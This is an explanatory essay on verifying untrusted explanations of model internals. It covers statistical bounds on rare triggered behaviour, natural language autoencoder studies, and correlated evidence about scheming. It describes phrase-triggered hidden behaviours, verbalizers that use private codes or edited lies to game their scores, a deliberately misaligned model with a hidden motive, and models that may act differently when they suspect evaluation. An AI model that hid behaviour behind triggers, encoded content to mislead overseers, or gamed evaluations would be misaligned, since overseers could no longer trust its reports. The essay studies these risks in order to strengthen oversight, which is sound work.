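Suppose users count a text as a failure if the law misses any score in it by more than 2, and they find no failures in n randomly drawn texts. If a fraction p of all texts would fail, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, users can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

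A run of 6,600 texts with no failures therefore shows only that failures occur in fewer than about one text in 2,200. The table gives the chance that a run of this size contains at least one example of a behavior, for rarer and more common behaviors.

| How often the behavior occurs | Chance of seeing it in 6,600 texts | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
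| 1 in 10,000 | 48% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.4% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 3 million |

A model that processes 50 million texts a day would still show the one-in-a-million behavior about 50 times a day. If a particular phrase triggers the behavior, anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it every time. The 3/n bound does not cover an attacker's texts, because it applies only to texts drawn in the same way as the sample.

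Help from other models doesn't remove the need for large samples. Canetti and colleagues study refereed learning, in which a learner chooses between two models with help from two provers, at least one of them honest. They prove that to be sure of choosing a model whose loss is within η of the better one's, the learner needs at least 1/η true values, or a million if η is one in a million. This bound holds for a learner that sees true values only for randomly drawn inputs, since it can't check an exception that a prover points out. It also holds for a learner that can look up the true value of any input but knows how common inputs are only from its samples, since it can't tell whether the exception is common enough to matter.

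Users can measure how an attention head behaves on any text and count how common that text is. A proposer can therefore prove that an exception exists by naming a text, but can't prove in this way that there are none. It makes sense to ask several proposers for exceptions, keep those that measurement confirms, and give little weight to a report that there are none.

Sometimes users can check every case. In the first layer of a language model, a head's score for a pair depends only on the two tokens and their positions, because no earlier component has added information from the rest of the text. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and uses only the distance between positions. For texts of 200 tokens, there are about 500 billion combinations of two tokens and a distance, and one graphics processor can check them all in minutes. Users would then know the law's largest error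 exactly, with no need for a confidence level. In a later layer, a head's score can depend on the whole text, and there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of that length, which is too many to check.

A mathematical proof can cover all those texts without listing them. The score is the product of two vectors, q and k, divided by the square root of m, the number of entries in each, so

$$|s| = \frac{|q\cdot k|}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sqrt m}$$

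Most language models rescale each token's vector before it enters a head, which limits how long q and k can be. If the limits are 8 and 12 and m is 64, no text can produce a score above 12. The law's highest prediction, for a word repeated immediately, is about 6.3, so the proof does not rule out a hidden exception that scores almost six points more than the law predicts. Tighter bounds take much more computation, particularly in large networks. Where a proof or an exhaustive check is tight enough, users don't need to trust the proposer.

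### What the words mean

If users rename r to "recognizes people", the formula still gives the same number for every pair, so its scores don't change. The scores therefore don't measure whether the name is accurate, even when the formula scores well.

Part of a gloss may only restate a definition, such as that r is 1 for repeated words, which anyone can confirm by reading the few lines of code that compute r. "Looks for earlier copies" goes slightly further, suggesting that the head compares the words itself instead of reading an earlier component's record. "Keeps track of the person in the story" goes much further. To test wording like this, users have to find a prediction that follows from the words but not from the formula. For example, if the head keeps track of people, it should give a bonus to the pair "Anna" and "she", for which r is 0. If nobody can find such a prediction, the gloss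 is only a label, and a neutral label like "r" is less likely to mislead.

Some researchers have tried to score the words directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's activation h at a single token (here a long list of numbers from one layer) and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

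$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. This is one minus the normalized error used for the attention head. The systems they evaluated, for three Claude models, reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

High-scoring texts still contained many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check claims about the passage Claude Opus 4.6 had been reading, since those claims can be compared with the passage. About 64% of claims about the passage's general theme were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those about details. Most wrong claims were related to the passage. In one case, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Training raised the reconstruction score, but the rate of false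 claims stayed about the same.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, neighbors can still find a house described as "the one with the blue door" after the owner has painted the door green. For the attention head, such a test would have a second model rebuild the formula from the gloss. If the proposer added "and it ignores names" to the gloss, the second model could still rebuild the same formula, so the added claim would not lower the score even if it were false.

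Several experiments support this distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who developed a similar system independently. Its texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at determining what kind of activation it was. The paper also describes a later robustness study on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A verbalizer normally starts by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage, but one verbalizer in the study learned from deliberately false statements instead. After the full training, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although fewer than 1% of its claims were true. Only about 8% of the normal version's claims were true, down from 21% before the reconstruction training. The false statements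 usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may account for much of the score. The percentages come from a small model with less training data than Anthropic used, so they are not estimates for Claude, but the study shows that a verbalizer can score highly with almost no true claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on each claim. For a text z and a claim c, the test is

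$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

where r is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and z with the subscript ¬c is the same text with that one claim changed to a false alternative. The texts averaged 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. This is a lower bound, because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic that the activation was known to contain only 28% of the time. The score mostly reflected the general subject, and many of the details were probably missing from the activation in the first place.

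In toy experiments where he knew the exact contents of each activation, Dingeto also found *private codes*, false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. If a verbalizer always wrote "copper" for silver, the reconstructor could recover silver every time, while a human reader would be misled. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of this wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in their systems, where paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. An untrusted proposer could still exploit the score without a code. When an adversary in Dingeto's experiments edited texts to score as high as possible while lying, it avoided about 87% of the penalty that the lies would otherwise have caused.

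A more independent check reads the activation without using the text. Dingeto trained a small language model so that a simple linear classifier could read certain words from its activations. The classifier then ranked a lie as more suspicious than a true claim 95% of the time, even after the adversary's edits. Without this training, the classifier did no better than chance. Users have to retrain the model they are studying, and the method works only for content they chose in advance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding method. One model recovers the source text from an activation, and a separate, unchanged model answers questions about the recovered text. This improved the recovery of details by up to 9.3 percentage points over the best earlier method. But neither approach shows what the model uses the information in an activation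 for.

To judge these claims, users need predictions that can fail. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. In one such conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data that paired translated English questions with answers left in the original language. They also tested whether the texts mentioned evaluation more often when the model suspected it was being evaluated. Such mentions became more common when they pushed the model's activations towards that suspicion, and tended to become less common when they made the test questions more realistic. This shows that the frequency of mentions varies with the suspicion, but not that a given percentage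 of mentions means an equal level of suspicion.

Texts like these can be a valuable source of leads even when many of their claims are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes an exercise in which an automated auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time with access to such texts, compared with under 3% without them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. The team considers tools that put activations into words useful in monitors, some of which Anthropic already runs in production, but not reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. This is a sensible way to use unscored words, because people can investigate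 an alarm and dismiss it if it is false, but they have nothing to investigate when a monitor raises no alarm.

Users can likewise accept a gloss from an untrusted proposer as a suggestion. They don't need to trust the proposer for the parts they can confirm by reading the code or running an experiment, but the proposer's claim is their only support for the rest.

### What the explanation leaves out

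"It does nothing else" sounds like a modest addition to a law that fits well. Suppose the law explains 97% of the variation in the scores, and users recorded the scores precisely enough that none of the remaining 3% is noise. This limits the law's average error, but the limit on any particular error is much weaker. Let R be the unexplained share, σ² the variance of the scores, and p the share of pairs on which the law is off by Δ. Those pairs alone contribute pΔ² to the mean squared error, which can't exceed Rσ², so

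$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{R/p}$$

With σ = 2 and R = 0.03, the remainder could consist of errors of about 0.35 on every pair, which would hardly matter, or errors of 6.9 on one pair in 400 and none elsewhere. Suppose those are the pairs in which the earlier token is the "not" in an instruction such as "do not reveal the password". Scores are exponentiated to produce weights, so an extra 6.9 makes the weight on "not" about 1,000 times as large relative to the other tokens. This could be what makes the model follow the instruction. If an engineer replaced the head with the law, the model might start revealing passwords, even though the law accounts for 97% of the variation.

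Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, raised a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces part of a language model's activity, the model gets somewhat worse at predicting the next word. The decline often looks small on the usual scale, but Bushnaq estimated that it was typically equivalent to cutting the model's training compute to less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original amount. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and still raise the average prediction error only slightly. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of the time, but the same warning applies whenever people judge an explanation by an average over ordinary text.

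How much a proposer appears to have covered also depends on where it measured. The attention score determines how much the head draws on each token but not what it copies from that token, so even a perfect law for s would omit part of what the head does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one verbalizer just before the middle layer of the misaligned model from the auditing exercise, and it produced texts that mentioned the hidden motive. Another, trained two-thirds of the way through the layers, produced texts that often mentioned the odd behaviors the motive caused but not the motive itself. In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long and found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had openly written down, apparently because the sample missed the passages where the model expressed it.

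To look for an important omission, users can first sort the held-out pairs by the law's error and read the worst few hundred, rather than rely on the average. This would quickly turn up a case like "not". They can then replace the head with the law, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs, and sort texts by how much the model's answers change. This can reveal small errors that affect the answers a lot. Both lists cover only the texts that users ran, so those texts should include the kinds of requests and instructions they care about.

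A proposer can also leave out whole components. Suppose a model has 144 heads, and the proposer submits laws for 30 of them with the comment that nothing else was worth explaining. Even if all 30 laws score perfectly, users learn nothing about the other 114 heads. They can test the comment by removing those heads, singly and in groups (since heads can compensate for one another), and measuring the effect on the behaviors they care about. Users could also choose which heads to explain instead of leaving that choice to the proposer. Both approaches depend on the users' own list of important behaviors, and the proposer's assurance that this list is complete should carry no weight.

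### From a law to a conclusion about safety

Even a complete and correct account of the head would not show whether the model is safe. Someone would still have to judge how much the head's behavior matters and combine that judgment with other evidence. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that these steps could produce dangerously misleading conclusions even if the AI systems doing the research are not *scheming*, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

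A task is *crisp* if people can verify success and *fuzzy* if there is no clear standard for it. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is measuring a law's error on fresh texts. Deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognizing a bus in a picture, but on others human judgment is systematically wrong. Safety research depends on these hard-to-supervise tasks because researchers can't deploy a powerful model in a dangerous situation just to see whether it causes harm. They have to measure something else and judge how far the result applies to that situation. In most sciences, later experiments would expose a bad judgment, but in safety research an overly optimistic conclusion could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

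Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI systems do more of the research. The systems may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to finding, or use arguments that people can't follow. They also produce so much work that it becomes hard to trace which results depend on the same assumptions. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they may all make the same mistake.

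Shared mistakes matter most when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming but all rest on the same unproven theory. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's test always clears an honest model but clears a scheming one half the time. If the tests are independent and all ten clear the model, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case every test clears every model. The probability of scheming is then

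$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9\times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

which is about ninety times as high, though none of the ten papers reported a wrong result.

If the same code recorded all the attention scores and it recorded the wrong layer, a thousand scored laws could all fit their data and none would describe the intended head. This could happen even with an honest proposer, and a larger held-out set from the same code would not expose the error.

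One reply is that narrow results with a clear measure of success are still useful, even if they can't establish safety alone. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift at Google DeepMind that fits this view, though they were not responding to Bowkis and colleagues. Their team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving specific problems on which it could measure progress. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that breaking up a difficult judgment is useful if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole.

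The reply is right about the results themselves. If a law predicts a head's scores on fresh texts, that result holds whatever a reviewer thinks of the proposer's theory, and it can rule out a mistaken account of the head. Testing a law this way also leaves fewer steps to human judgment. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about combining results, because adding more narrow results doesn't show what they have in common. Users can reduce that problem by rerunning some of the measurements with separately written code, other texts and another proposer. They still have to judge for themselves how relevant the law is to safety, and a good score gives them no reason to defer to the proposer on that question.

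### Splitting an explanation into claims

Before accepting a proposed explanation, users can work out which parts of it the score has tested. A person or model other than the proposer should do the splitting, as follows:

1. Rewrite the explanation as short sentences that each make one claim, and give any inference its own sentence. Words like "so" and "therefore" usually mark one.
2. Change each claim to a false alternative, leave the others alone, and check whether any number that reaches the scorer would change. If none would, the claim is unscored.
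3. For each scored claim, write down the texts, the error margin and the confidence level that apply.
4. For each unscored claim, name an observation that would come out differently if the claim were false. Either make that observation or mark the claim as unverified.

The second step adapts Dingeto's test. Each edit should change only one claim, because he found that careless edits could make a score seem several times more dependent on a claim than it was. When the explanation is a formula, users can often do this step by reading it, since a claim that doesn't affect ŝ can't affect the score.

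The table applies the procedure to the law and the proposer's note. For the scored result, we assume that the law passed the earlier test on 6,623 new texts, which allowed a true loss of at most 0.10.

| Claim | Scored? | Evidence that could check it | Trust still needed in the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law's average loss on web pages is at most 0.10 | Yes | The held-out test | None, if users control the test |
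| The law holds on every text | Only for common failures | A proof, an exhaustive check or a search for exceptions | Full trust for failures that these would miss |
| r is 1 for repeated words | No | Reading the code that computes r | None |
| The head compares the words itself | No | Erasing any earlier record of repeated words | Little, if the result is clear |
| The head does nothing else | No | Reading the largest errors, measuring what the head copies and replacing the head | Full trust for behaviors nobody tested |
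| The head has no bearing on safety | No | Tests of the whole model and human judgment | Users should not rely on the proposer here |

The table separates the definition of r from the claim about how the head works, although the note covered both with the phrase "looks for earlier copies". It also separates "does nothing else" from the conclusion about safety, although the note joined the two with "so". Without these separations, a reader might take the law's good score as support for the entire note.

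Users can then store the scored result in their own words, such as "on web pages from this collection, the law's average capped loss is at most 0.10, with 99% confidence". The proposer's note belongs in a separate field marked as unverified, so that someone who later searches the accepted laws for "safe" doesn't find the proposer's untested opinion next to the score.
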